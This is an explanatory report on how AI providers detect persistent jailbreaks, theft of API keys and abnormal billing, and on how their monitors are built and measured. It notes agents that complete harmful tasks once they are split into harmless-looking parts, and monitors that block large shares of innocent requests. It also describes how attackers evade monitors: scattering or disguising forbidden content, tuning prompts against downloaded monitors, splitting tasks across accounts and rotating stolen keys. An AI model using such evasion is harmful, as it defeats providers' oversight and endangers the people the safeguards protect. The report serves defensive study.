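# How AI providers detect persistent jailbreaks and abnormal API billing

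## What are persistent jailbreaks and abnormal API billing, and what can a provider see?

An application programming interface (API) lets one piece of software use another over the internet. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI sell API access to their AI models. A customer's program sends text, a model on the company's servers answers, and the customer pays by the amount of text. Cloud platforms such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure sell the same kind of access to other companies' models. A provider is any company that serves a model to customers, whether it built the model or only hosts it.

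Providers watch this traffic for two kinds of abuse. The first is jailbreaking, which means using an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards exist to prevent. A jailbreak is persistent if it keeps working. The second is using model access that somebody else pays for, which often shows up as abnormal billing. One person can do both at once by running a jailbreak through a stolen credential.

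### From the customer's software to the bill

Suppose a small shop runs a chatbot that answers questions about its products. When a visitor types a question, the shop's software puts it in a request, usually after a system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions ("you are a support agent for this shop"). The models keep nothing between requests, as Microsoft says of those it hosts, so each new question must come with the earlier turns of the conversation, either sent by the shop's software or retrieved from the provider's storage.

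The request also carries an API key, a secret string that lets software use the model and charges the use to the key's owner. A key proves only that the sender has it, so anyone who copies it can spend the owner's money from any computer, unless the owner has restricted it. According to Anthropic's *Authentication* guide, owners can limit a key to certain network addresses, give it an expiry date, or replace it with short-lived tokens. Newer keys act as a particular user or piece of software and stop working when that user or software leaves the organisation. An older type isn't tied to either and keeps working after its creator leaves.

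The provider's server looks up the key to find the organisation it belongs to, which is the customer's whole account. Customers can divide an organisation into smaller units, for example to keep testing separate from the live product. Anthropic calls these workspaces, and OpenAI calls them projects. According to OpenAI's *API Overview*, each request counts towards the usage of one organisation and one project. The server also gives the request a unique ID and applies the customer's limits. Anthropic's *API overview* lists limits on requests per minute, tokens per minute and monthly spend.

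Tokens are the short chunks of text, often a word or part of one, that a model reads and writes. Providers bill by the token, so they count the input tokens, including the system prompt, and the output tokens. This is called metering. A sample response in Anthropic's documentation has 2,095 input tokens and 503 output tokens. At the prices on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, an exchange of that size costs about 3.7 cents.

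Anthropic's *Usage and Cost API* normally shows customers their figures within five minutes of a request, and it can break down token use by key and by minute. It breaks down costs only by day and by workspace, not by key, so a customer who wants to know which key is responsible for abnormal charges has to look at token use.

### What persists in a persistent jailbreak

Sometimes the part of a jailbreak that persists is the prompt. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an AI lab that wanted the reasoning the Claude models work through before they answer. Anthropic withholds the raw version so that competitors cannot train on it. The lab sent over twelve thousand test requests, each with a different trick for extracting the reasoning. Most failed, but the lab wanted prompts it could reuse, and it ran a larger campaign with the tricks that had worked.

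In other cases an instruction persists because someone has stored it in a project file or memory feature that later sessions will load. Anthropic describes an espionage group that saved target lists, stolen credentials and standing instructions between sessions so that each session could resume the campaign. Some propaganda operations reused files of doctrine almost word for word across hundreds of sessions. Anthropic does not call these files jailbreaks, and most stored instructions are ordinary. But someone who stores a jailbreak this way has to write it only once. The provider sees the text each time a request includes it, but generally can't see the file on the customer's disk or who put it there.

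A person can also persist by switching accounts. The largest covert harvesting campaign that Anthropic has measured, which it attributes to operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts. After Anthropic banned them, the traffic quickly moved to a second set. This kind of persistence requires only the operator and a supply of accounts, even if no prompt or session survives. A count of banned accounts is therefore a poor measure of how much abuse a provider has stopped.

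### When a bill is abnormal

A bill is abnormal when it departs from the customer's usual pattern, whether in the amount, the time of day, the model used or the place the requests come from. Many causes are innocent. For example, a company's usage may rise tenfold overnight after a product launch, or a faulty program may retry the same failed task thousands of times over a weekend. Criminal causes can produce the same rise in tokens per hour. A thief may have found the customer's API key in published code, or someone may be reselling access, so that many strangers send requests through a single key.

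The theft of model access has been called LLMjacking since May 2024, when *LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024) described an attack seen by researchers at the security company Sysdig. The attackers had taken cloud credentials from a system that ran vulnerable web software, and had a script that could test credentials against ten AI services. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* credits the company's Threat Research Team with coining the term. LLM stands for large language model, and *LLMjacking* (Morin, 2026) explains that the rest of the word follows cryptojacking and proxyjacking, older schemes in which intruders use a victim's machines to mine cryptocurrency or a victim's connection to carry other people's traffic.

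Brucato put the possible damage at over $46,000 a day. The estimate starts from the most tokens that AWS would let one customer process, 500,000 a minute, which cost $8 at the average price of Claude 2. Brucato then assumed that the thief runs at that limit in four regions at once for 24 hours: $8 × 60 × 24 × 4 = $46,080. This is the maximum at the prices and limits of early 2024, not an actual loss, and a thief who wants to keep a key for a month has good reason to stay far below it.

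### Who sees what

A provider might use three kinds of data. Content is the text of prompts and answers. Usage metadata are the other records of a request, such as its time, API key, network address, model, token count and cost. Payment and identity data cover the customer's card, email address, phone number and any proof of identity.

Brucato's sample logs from AWS show that the first two can be recorded separately. The standard activity log recorded the user, network address, client software, region and model, but not the prompt or answer. Prompts and answers went to a separate log, which existed only if the customer had set it up. The attackers queried that setting early on, and the proxy software whose signature appeared in the attack is written to avoid any AWS key with content logging turned on.

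| Party | Content | Usage metadata | Payment and identity data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker of the model, selling directly | Passes through its systems; what it keeps depends on the contract | Yes, across all its customers | Its customers', seldom their users' |
| Maker of the model, where AWS runs the service | No | No access to the service's logs | AWS has the billing relationship |
| Cloud platform running the service | Passes through its systems; stored for some models | Yes | Its customers' |
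| Gateway in between | Everything it relays | Yes, for each of its own users | Whatever its users gave it |
| Customer | Its own traffic, if it keeps a log | Its own, by key | Its own users' |

As the second row shows, a model's maker may be unable to see prompts and answers when another company hosts the model. On Bedrock, the AWS service for hosted models, AWS copies the maker's software into accounts that the maker cannot enter, so the maker has no access to logs, prompts or answers, according to AWS's *Data protection* page. Microsoft also keeps prompts and answers on Azure away from OpenAI. Microsoft scans them itself, and if its software finds signs of recurring abuse, it may select a sample for review by an AI model and then, if necessary, by staff.

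Claude Fable 5 was an exception for a while in 2026. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that customers who wanted the model had to let their prompts and outputs go to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days and could have people read them. Under the current terms in AWS's *Data retention*, Anthropic receives nothing and any human review happens inside AWS. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS stores all Fable 5 traffic for up to 30 days for automated checks, and its staff may look at what a classifier flags. Some customers qualify for an exemption. AWS stores nothing for the older Claude Opus 4.8.

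Two customers can use the same Claude model in the same cloud but have different companies monitoring them, depending on which service they use. Anthropic and Amazon each operate a Claude service on AWS (Amazon's is Bedrock), and Anthropic and Google each operate one on Google Cloud. Anthropic also operates the Claude service in Microsoft Foundry. Someone Anthropic has banned can try again on Bedrock, where Anthropic has no logs that would let it recognise the pattern.

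A gateway is a service that takes requests from many users and forwards them to one or more providers. Many gateways are ordinary businesses. A gateway can look to the provider like a single very busy customer, with its individual users visible only through what they write. A gateway's operator can see every exchange, and Anthropic reports that operators of illicit gateways often save these exchanges without telling their users.

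Customers know things that no provider can work out from traffic, such as when they launched a new app. But a thief's requests go directly to the provider without passing through the customer's servers. A sample usage record from Anthropic lists the key's ID, workspace, model and token counts, but no text, so a victim who relies on such records can see how much the thief used but not what for.

### Measuring a monitor

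A monitor is a system, separate from the model's own refusals, that scores traffic and flags or blocks it. For example, a monitor might score 10,020 conversations, 20 of them abusive, and flag 16 of the abusive ones along with 100 of the 10,000 innocent ones.

Recall is the share of real abuse that the monitor flags, here 16 out of 20, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent traffic that it flags, here 100 out of 10,000, or 1%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 16 out of 116, or about 14%. Because abuse is rare, about six out of seven flags can be wrong even when the false-positive rate is 1%.

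The false-positive rate also depends on whether the provider counts conversations or accounts. If the innocent conversations came from 500 customers and each false flag hit a different customer, the rate would be 1% by conversation but 20% by account. Readers can learn very little from a published rate unless the provider states which unit it used.

Time to detect is how long abuse runs, or how many steps it takes, before the monitor flags it. A thief spending at Brucato's ceiling of $1,920 an hour costs the victim $5,760 if flagged after three hours and about $92,000 if flagged after a weekend. Cutting off the key then takes only a few seconds, according to OpenAI. Anthropic describes one stolen key that criminals used for roughly three weeks, but does not say when anyone first noticed.

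### A jailbreak on somebody else's key

In late July 2024, according to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*, Microsoft found that customers' API keys were being used to generate illicit content. The investigation showed that the requests, which appeared to come from paying customers, came from thieves who had scraped the keys from public websites.

Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a group the company tracks as Storm-2139, which sold stolen access to generative AI services together with a working jailbreak and instructions. Some members wrote tools for getting past the services' safeguards. Others adapted the tools and supplied them to end users, often at several levels of service and price. The end users used them to make images, many of them sexual images of celebrities.

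According to Anthropic, a thief can sell a stolen AI credential, use it to get computing power at someone else's expense, and hide behind it, since the activity appears under the key owner's name. For example, a French-speaking hacktivist who attacked European political parties in the spring of 2026 ran the campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys. The hacktivist's software rotated between the keys so that the requests blended in with those of the legitimate owners.

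When a key is stolen, monitoring content may well flag the attack, but the flagged account belongs to the victim. Banning it takes the victim's product offline while the thief moves on to the next key. Monitoring only bills shows a long-standing customer using somewhat more than last month. If the key belongs to the shop with the chatbot, a small rise in tokens or a new network address means little by itself, and questions about breaking into a political party's website would cast suspicion on the shop. Only the combination of these signs, on a key previously used just to answer questions about products, suggests that someone else is using it.

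## How can a provider detect a jailbreak, and tell that it keeps working?

To stop a persistent jailbreak, a provider has to notice it in a conversation and then recognise it when someone uses it again, perhaps reworded or on a newer model. Researchers have measured the first step much more thoroughly than the second.

### Checking prompts and answers

A classifier is a model that sorts text into categories, here harmful and harmless. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the design that Anthropic's later monitors build on. The design starts from a constitution, a written list of permitted and forbidden content. A version for chemical weapons permits explaining high-school chemistry but forbids explaining how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes sample questions and answers for the listed categories, and software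 then translates and rephrases them and wraps them in known jailbreaks. The researchers train the classifiers on these examples and on harmless text from contractors. When a new danger comes up, they can edit the list and generate new examples.

One classifier checks the prompt. Another checks the answer as the model writes it and estimates, after every token, how likely the finished answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system cuts the answer off. This only works if the surrounding software works correctly. In testing, a software error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, and one attacker's report looked like a complete success until the researchers found the error.

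The researchers were mainly worried about universal jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that get detailed answers to nearly every forbidden question in a field. Attackers also have the most reason to keep using these, because one strategy works for nearly every question. The researchers invited 405 people to attack a prototype, offered up to $15,000, and set ten questions related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody got all ten answered in even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused far more innocent requests than later versions did. One later version blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised refusals on Claude.ai traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing power needed by 23.7%.

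Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that checking prompts and answers separately can miss some attacks. An attacker can scatter a forbidden question through a long text so that no part of the prompt looks harmful. Or the attacker can have the model disguise its answer so that it seems harmless to anyone who hasn't read the question. Both methods make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's score on a test of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under another. Because the loss varied so much, the researchers expect attackers to find versions that reduce the model's capability less.

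Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the prompt. It needed 50% more compute than the older design, so they put a lighter classifier in front of it that passes on only suspicious exchanges, about 10% of traffic. In the final version, an even lighter activation probe (explained below) does the first screening. In the table, a serious jailbreak is one that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

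| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Attempts | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Activation probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

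The final system uses roughly 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier alone, but its gain in robustness is less certain. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about four serious jailbreaks. Finding only one is encouraging, but the counts are too small to show how much better the new system is. Expert attackers outside the paid programme also found universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% of 2025, but their own rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073%, so the new architecture accounts for little of that drop.

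### Reading the model's internal state

For each token a model processes, every layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. An activation probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input instead of the text. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability of harm. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. Running a small separate model over the same token takes about 8 billion.

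Training a probe is more complicated because the researchers' labels apply to whole exchanges, and a harmful exchange often opens harmlessly. A probe that flagged every such opening would interrupt innocent people. The researchers therefore gave the most weight in training to the tokens with the highest harm scores, so a low score on a harmless opening carried almost no penalty. They also averaged scores over 16 tokens to keep one odd word from ending a conversation.

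On about 7,000 recorded jailbreak exchanges, a probe did almost as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The two together did better than either alone because they made different mistakes. However, the probe flagged more harmless science questions. In the production design, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe scores all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to the classifier. The final decision uses both scores. The 0.05% refusal rate comes from December 2025, when the system scored real traffic without blocking any.

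Cyber misuse is harder to detect because attackers and defenders do many of the same things. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that Reflection AI built for its model Beam. The probe carries a running summary from token to token, so the score for a command late in a session depends on what came before. The researchers also labelled each chunk of a session (a request, action or explanation) separately, which lets the score fall again after a refusal. They set the threshold to flag at most 5% of benign sessions in a calibration set. On new sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks and flagged 5.44% of benign sessions. Kimi K3, a large general-purpose model that read the text and a written policy, caught 72.7% of harmful chunks.

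The comparison somewhat favours the probe, which was trained on about a million chunks labelled by the same process as the test data. Kimi K3 had only its instructions and one try at each chunk. On isolated requests, text monitors did better than the probe at low false-positive rates. The probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions and Kimi K3 flagged 0.03%, although Kimi K3 scored whole sessions instead of following them token by token.

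With 64 simultaneous users, the probe slowed Beam's output by 0.6% when it ran on an extra graphics processor, separate from the four running the model. When it shared those four, it slowed output by 4.8%, and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

### Flagging at the right moment

A monitor can be good at telling harmful conversations from harmless ones and still flag them at the wrong point. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, University of Oxford, 2026) tests 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents, which are models that work through a task in steps with tools such as email. Some transcripts contain decomposition attacks, in which a user splits a harmful task into parts that each look harmless. Others contain prompt injections, in which something the agent reads contains a malicious instruction.

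For each harmful transcript, the researchers marked a harm window, which runs from the step where the agent first commits to anything harmful to the step where it carries out the attacker's goal. In one example, the agent drafts a phishing email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, and emails out stolen data at message 68. A monitor gets credit if its first flag falls between messages 25 and 68.

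The usual score for a monitor is the AUC, the chance that it ranks a random harmful transcript above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. The best monitors that judged the agent's actions reached 0.95 on decomposition attacks and 0.99 on injections. But when the researchers allowed these monitors to flag at most 10% of harmless transcripts, the first flag came within the harm window in only 33–50% of decomposition attacks. In nearly all the others, it came too early.

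Whether an early flag is a failure depends on what the provider does with it. Cutting off an agent during a preparatory step may interrupt legitimate work, but an early flag does no harm if an analyst will read the whole transcript anyway. Of the 21 early flags the researchers examined, only one had nothing harmful before it. The transcripts are synthetic. A single model, Gemma 4, wrote all the agents' messages and simulated their tools, so I would not expect the exact percentages to hold for real traffic.

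They also found that when the agent refused at the first harmful step, monitors built on most of the models tested still flagged 28–48% of the transcripts. These flags are for attempts, and a provider that counts attempts and successes together can't tell whether a jailbreak works.

### Keeping part of the monitor secret

Anyone can download popular monitors such as Llama Guard. An attacker can test thousands of prompts against a downloaded copy, keep the ones it doesn't flag, and send only those to the provider, which never sees the failed attempts.

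*Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (Aremu, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving each provider a secret key that determines a random direction in the space of the model's activations. The provider then fine-tunes the model, or trains it further, so that its activations line up with that direction when an answer is harmful and point away from it when the answer is harmless. To check an answer, the provider measures how closely the activations line up with the direction. An attacker who knows the method can build a practice monitor, but it will have a different key, so a prompt that evades it may not evade the real one.

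In the experiments, each monitor flagged 1% of harmless answers. Prompts tuned against a practice monitor evaded the three monitors without keys at least 79% of the time, and the one with a key 37% of the time. Tuning against four keys at once didn't help. Only 16 of 1,000 candidate prompts evaded the monitor with all four keys, and six of those also evaded it with a fifth key.

Fine-tuning lowered the model's scores on standard tests by up to 2.2 percentage points. Even when jailbreaks weren't tuned to evade any monitor, the keyed monitor missed between 34% and 68% of harmful answers, depending on the kind of attack. The 37% figure also depends on the attacker never finding out which answers the monitor flagged. If the provider blocks flagged answers immediately, the attacker learns from each block and can keep adjusting. A secret key is therefore more useful for silent logging than for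 blocking, and a provider that blocks also needs to detect people making repeated attempts.

### Recognising the same jailbreak again

The simplest way to recognise a text is with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from it. Identical texts have identical hashes, so a provider can check a prompt against millions of known jailbreaks almost instantly. But changing even one comma changes the hash. In the largest harvesting campaign Anthropic has measured, the operators put one fixed prompt into every request. Hashing that passage alone would produce a match each time, but hashing the whole request would not, because the rest of it changed with each new task.

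Near-duplicate matching can find the shared passage even when the provider doesn't know where it begins. For example, two 440-word prompts might each consist of the same 400-word template followed by 40 words of their own. The provider splits each prompt into overlapping five-word sequences: words 1 to 5, words 2 to 6, and so on. If no sequence repeats within a prompt, each prompt has 436 sequences, and the two share the 396 that lie entirely within the template. Together they have 436 + 436 − 396 = 476 distinct sequences. Their Jaccard similarity, the number of shared sequences divided by the number of distinct ones, is 396 / 476, or 0.83. Two unrelated prompts would score close to zero.

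Comparing every new prompt with every old one in this way would take too long. A common shortcut called MinHash hashes each five-word sequence in a prompt and keeps only the smallest value, then repeats this with, say, 100 different hash functions. The provider needs to store only those 100 values for each prompt. For each hash function, the chance that two prompts have the same smallest value equals their Jaccard similarity, so about 83 of the 100 values would match for the two prompts above.

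Legitimate requests can also be very similar. A shop's chatbot, for example, sends the same system prompt with every question, so most of its requests resemble each other. The provider has to remove this repeated text before comparing requests, or compare them only with known jailbreak prompts. It still has to check the repeated text separately, in case it contains the jailbreak.

Rewording is a bigger problem, because changing one word can stop five sequences from matching. Embeddings are less affected by rewording. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. But an embedding reflects the topic of a text as well as the jailbreak technique. Two questions about the same poison may therefore have similar embeddings even if only one is harmful, and the same jailbreak applied to two different topics may produce quite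 different embeddings.

Embeddings can also reveal new behavior that many users have taken up. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen et al., 2026) describes a monitor that the security company Sangfor runs in production. For each conversation, the system computes the average distance to the ten most similar examples in the monitor's training data. It keeps conversations whose average distance is above the 99th percentile for the training data itself, and groups them by similarity. Once a group has 30 conversations, a person decides whether it is a new kind of harm, an innocent new use, or noise. Sangfor uses this method to find new harmful topics. The researchers say jailbreak techniques vary too much to be detected reliably by automatic means, so staff collect them from customers, internal tests, research papers and security forums.

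*GuardrailAgent* (2026) instead describes a store of known jailbreak prompts and answers, periodically updated from public datasets. Ming and colleagues argue that such stores in general can only include attacks that have already occurred, and that they handle variants poorly. *GuardrailAgent* partly addresses this objection by also adding summaries of newly published jailbreak research, so the store includes descriptions of strategies as well as examples.

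An account's history can help when text matching is uncertain. Suppose an account sends twelve similar prompts, and the monitor blocks the first eleven but scores the twelfth just below the threshold. The twelfth looks acceptable on its own, but after eleven blocked versions, it may well be the one that worked. A stateful monitor, which remembers earlier traffic, can take this into account. For each attempt, it should record whether the monitor blocked the request, the model refused, or the model complied.

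The AI lab that sent Anthropic over twelve thousand test requests followed the same pattern on a much larger scale, then reused the tricks that had worked. Prompts are varied and refusals are common during a trial like this, whereas one would expect mass reuse to produce repeated text, few refusals and far more volume. If a provider watched only the refusal rate, the customer's behaviour would seem to improve just as the real abuse began.

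The trial is the best time to act, because the abuser hasn't yet gained much. It is also when the provider can learn most, because the few successes show exactly which weaknesses to fix. Anthropic gives no dates for the two phases, so outsiders can't tell how much warning the trial provided. A lab with many accounts can split the trial among them, so no single account's history shows the pattern.

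### Jailbreaks stored in memory, files or model weights

If a provider stores a customer's project files or memory entries itself, it can check them for jailbreaks when the customer saves them. It should check the text again when it arrives with a request, because a stored instruction that is harmless alone can be harmful in combination with a later question. The same problem with scattered questions led Cunningham and colleagues to score prompts and answers together.

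Providers can use hashes to avoid rescanning a file. If neither the file nor the monitor has changed, the earlier result for the file alone still stands. After the monitor is updated, the provider has to scan stored text again, or jailbreaks that the old version missed will remain undetected. Published detection rates are little help in judging how well these checks work. The 93.1% that Alfano and colleagues report covers users' requests and the model's assistance but excludes system messages, where software often puts standing instructions. Sangfor's monitor handles only a single request or a single request and its answer.

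If a provider lets customers fine-tune a model on their own examples, the training can weaken the model's refusals, and afterwards no suspicious text appears in the requests. The provider can screen the training examples. It can also test the original and fine-tuned models on the same set of harmful and harmless prompts before putting the new one into service, and withhold it if refusals of harmful prompts have dropped sharply. Classifiers that check answers need only the text, so they can work as before, but a probe may become less accurate because fine-tuning changes the activations.

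Limited evidence suggests that the internal signal can survive changes to a model. Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, found activation patterns that separate jailbreaks from ordinary prompts in several small open models. They took patterns from the standard chat version of Llama 3.1 8B and applied them to a copy without its safety training. By skipping the layers where the jailbreak pattern was strong, they blocked 78% of jailbreak attempts and preserved normal behaviour on 94% of harmless prompts. This result comes from one small model, and a customer's fine-tuning might change the activations more than removing the safety training did.

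### Retraining on captured jailbreaks

A provider can use a captured jailbreak to train a classifier to detect similar ones. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how few examples this takes, starting with one successful example of each of six jailbreak strategies. A language model wrote 1,000 imitations per strategy, aimed at different harmful requests, and the researchers fine-tuned a prompt classifier on these and ordinary prompts. The attacks' success rate fell more than 240-fold, and that of altered versions the system hadn't seen fell more than 15-fold.

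They also tried simpler methods: text-matching rules and a classifier based on embeddings. Both worked well on the original strategies but much less well on the altered ones. More imitations improved the fine-tuned classifier a great deal, but using a more capable model to write them brought only modest gains. The experiment assumes, however, that the provider finds out about successful jailbreaks soon after they happen. In practice, finding them may be the slowest part.

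Later systems automate more of the process. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports that Llama Guard blocked 72% of 100 plainly harmful prompts but did much worse on 300 disguised versions, and proposes a monitor that keeps updating itself. *DARWIN* (2026) describes a monitor that trains continuously against an automated attacker that keeps developing new jailbreaks. Its average recall on nine benchmarks was 95.0%. Benchmarks consist of harmful prompts that researchers have already collected, so this figure is weaker evidence of how well the monitor would detect a newly invented jailbreak.

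Sangfor's system has been updating a commercial product since April 2026. As Ming and colleagues describe it, staff first confirm a new threat and supply at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 training samples, half of them harmless. For a jailbreak that rewrites requests in classical Chinese, the harmless half is also in classical Chinese, so that the monitor doesn't learn to block the style. Sangfor keeps every sample that the current monitor classifies wrongly or with low confidence, and some of the easy ones. It then trains a new monitor on these and the samples kept from earlier rounds.

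A round takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours when staff did it by hand. In two months the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on the last one, a jailbreak in a language with little training data, and staff took over.

The results for role-play jailbreaks show why the harmless samples are necessary. Sangfor's original monitor caught 97.4% of the harmful role-play prompts, but it also flagged 66.9% of the harmless ones. After retraining, it caught 97.7% of the harmful prompts and flagged 1.7% of the harmless ones. A provider that measured only how many jailbreaks got through would have missed the original monitor's high false-positive rate.

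Before releasing a new version of the monitor, Sangfor tests it on the new threat and all earlier ones using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale up to 100. The new version must score at least 95 on the new threat and lose no more than five points on any earlier one. If it falls short, the system trains it further or generates new data. The version trained to catch classical-Chinese jailbreaks scored 96.7 on them in the first round, and the version five rounds later still scored 96.2.

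### Trying old jailbreaks on new models

A provider should run a similar test on new models before release, using a library of every jailbreak it has captured, because it may not have time afterward. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, operators of one harvesting campaign redirected nearly half their traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

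Jailbreaks developed on one model often fail on another, but some still work. Aremu and colleagues developed jailbreaks on one small open model, Mistral 7B, and tried them unchanged on another, Qwen2.5 7B, with no monitor in place. Between 12% and 32% still produced harmful answers, depending on the kind of attack. Even at 12%, someone with hundreds of saved prompts would have dozens that still work. The share could be higher between successive models from one company, which may have more in common than these two.

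Replaying recorded conversations is a cheaper test, but it shows only whether the monitor flags conversations that already took place. To learn how a new model responds, the provider has to send it the old prompts and grade the new answers. The provider also has to train a new probe, because a probe is fitted to one model's activations. People in old recordings weren't reacting to the monitor under test, so good replay results are weak evidence of how well it will work once attackers adapt.

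Providers also need to test older models for as long as customers can use them. Anthropic describes a researcher outside the United States who used Claude for work on dangerous strains of bird flu. Anthropic's classifiers blocked such work on the more capable models, so all the exchanges were with two weaker ones, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judges that the researcher got much less help as a result, but the work continued.

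### How to measure persistence

Sangfor's figure of 16 to 24 hours covers only the repair. The jailbreak may have been working for weeks before staff confirmed it, so a better measure would be the time from the first successful use to the first reliable block.

Suppose a jailbreak first works at 9 a.m. on Monday, the provider discovers it at 9 a.m. on Thursday, and retraining takes another 16 hours. The jailbreak has then worked for 88 hours, and a provider that published only its repair time would leave out the first 72. Halving the time to discovery would save 36 hours, compared with 8 for halving the retraining time.

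A provider can usually find a jailbreak's first success only by looking back. Once it has captured a jailbreak, it can search stored traffic for earlier near-duplicates and check which of them worked, but not if it deletes prompts immediately. The average detection time also leaves out jailbreaks that nobody discovers, so it looks better than it should. To correct for that, a provider could have its own testers start using new jailbreaks at known times and measure how long its monitors take to catch them.

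"Reliable" also needs a definition, because models' answers vary from one try to the next. A jailbreak that works one time in 20 has a 64% chance of working at least once in 20 independent tries. A provider might, for example, call a block reliable if fewer than 1% of new variants succeed in daily tests over a week. It should also report the false-positive rate, because a monitor that blocks every request would get a perfect result.

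The second measure is the share of old jailbreaks that still work after each update to a model or monitor. The provider should calculate it separately for the original prompts and for fresh variants, because the results can differ as much as the 240-fold and 15-fold reductions in the experiment by Peng and colleagues. It should count harmful tasks as well as attempts. When Alfano and colleagues replayed recorded attacks on Beam, their probe cut the share of attempts that succeeded without being flagged by 93%, from 8.27% to 0.56%. The number of harmful tasks with at least one such success fell by 79%, from 77 of 88 to 16. The task figure is closer to what a persistent abuser cares about, since one working prompt per task may be enough.

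Both measures should cover every model the provider sells, because attackers who give up on one model may move to another, and measuring only the first would make the problem look solved. Anthropic reports that employees of the Chinese lab Zhipu stopped trying to extract cyber skills from Anthropic's Fable model after its safeguards degraded their results. They switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and a model from another American lab because they thought those models had weaker safeguards.

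## How can misuse spread over many conversations and accounts be found?

Most of the monitors described so far check one conversation at a time. They can miss a decomposition attack if the attacker puts each harmless-looking part of the task in a separate conversation and combines the results elsewhere. To find it, a provider has to connect the conversations, which is much harder if the attacker uses a different account for each one.

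### Why one conversation isn't enough

A model will probably refuse a request to steal a shop's customer records. But a thief can ask for a list of the tables in a database in one conversation, a script that copies a table to a file in another, and help uploading a file in a third. These are everyday office tasks, so a monitor strict enough to flag them would also flag thousands of ordinary customers. The attackers in an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 split up their work this way.

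*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) measured the effect of splitting up 253 harmful tasks, such as falsifying invoices or audit records. A language model split each task into about six parts, and the researchers cleared the conversation after each part. Six of the seven AI agents tested refused 88–96% of the tasks when given them whole. When the tasks were split, these agents refused at least one part in only 5.5–16.6% of them. They fully completed 43–68% of the split tasks, compared with at most 2.8% of the whole ones. Separate monitors would have helped little, since three classifiers that saw the parts one at a time each judged about 97% of them harmless.

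Monitors do much better when they can see all the parts together, as they could in the transcripts that Pramod and colleagues tested.

*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) compared three ways of making the same harmful request to nine models. On average, the models gave substantial help in 18.7% of attempts when the whole request came in one prompt, 26% when it was spread over several turns of one conversation, and 37.4% when each part went to a new session. Splitting the request made no meaningful difference for two of the models.

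### How much splitting helps an attacker

A misuse test is not very informative if the attacker could have found the answers without the guarded model. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) therefore looked for questions that were both hard and forbidden. They took multiple-choice questions from an existing set on dangerous knowledge and had GPT-4.1 rewrite them to be more harmful.

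The researchers then applied three filters. First, several strong models that would answer the question had to give the same answer, which the researchers took as a sign that it was correct. This left 4,042 questions. Second, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models had to refuse the question, which left 1,227. Third, weaker models without safeguards had to answer it incorrectly in at least four of five runs. Fifty biology questions passed all three filters. A similar process produced 15 cybersecurity questions.

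The researchers compared decomposition with four kinds of jailbreak on the biology questions, allowing each method 12 calls to the guarded model per question. The table shows the share of questions answered correctly. Guessing would give 25% if there are four options, but refusals count as failures, so a model that refuses often can score below that.

| Guarded model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Improved decomposition |
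|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

Decomposition helped most against GPT-5, which was also the hardest to jailbreak. Where jailbreaks already worked well, splitting the question gained nothing over them.

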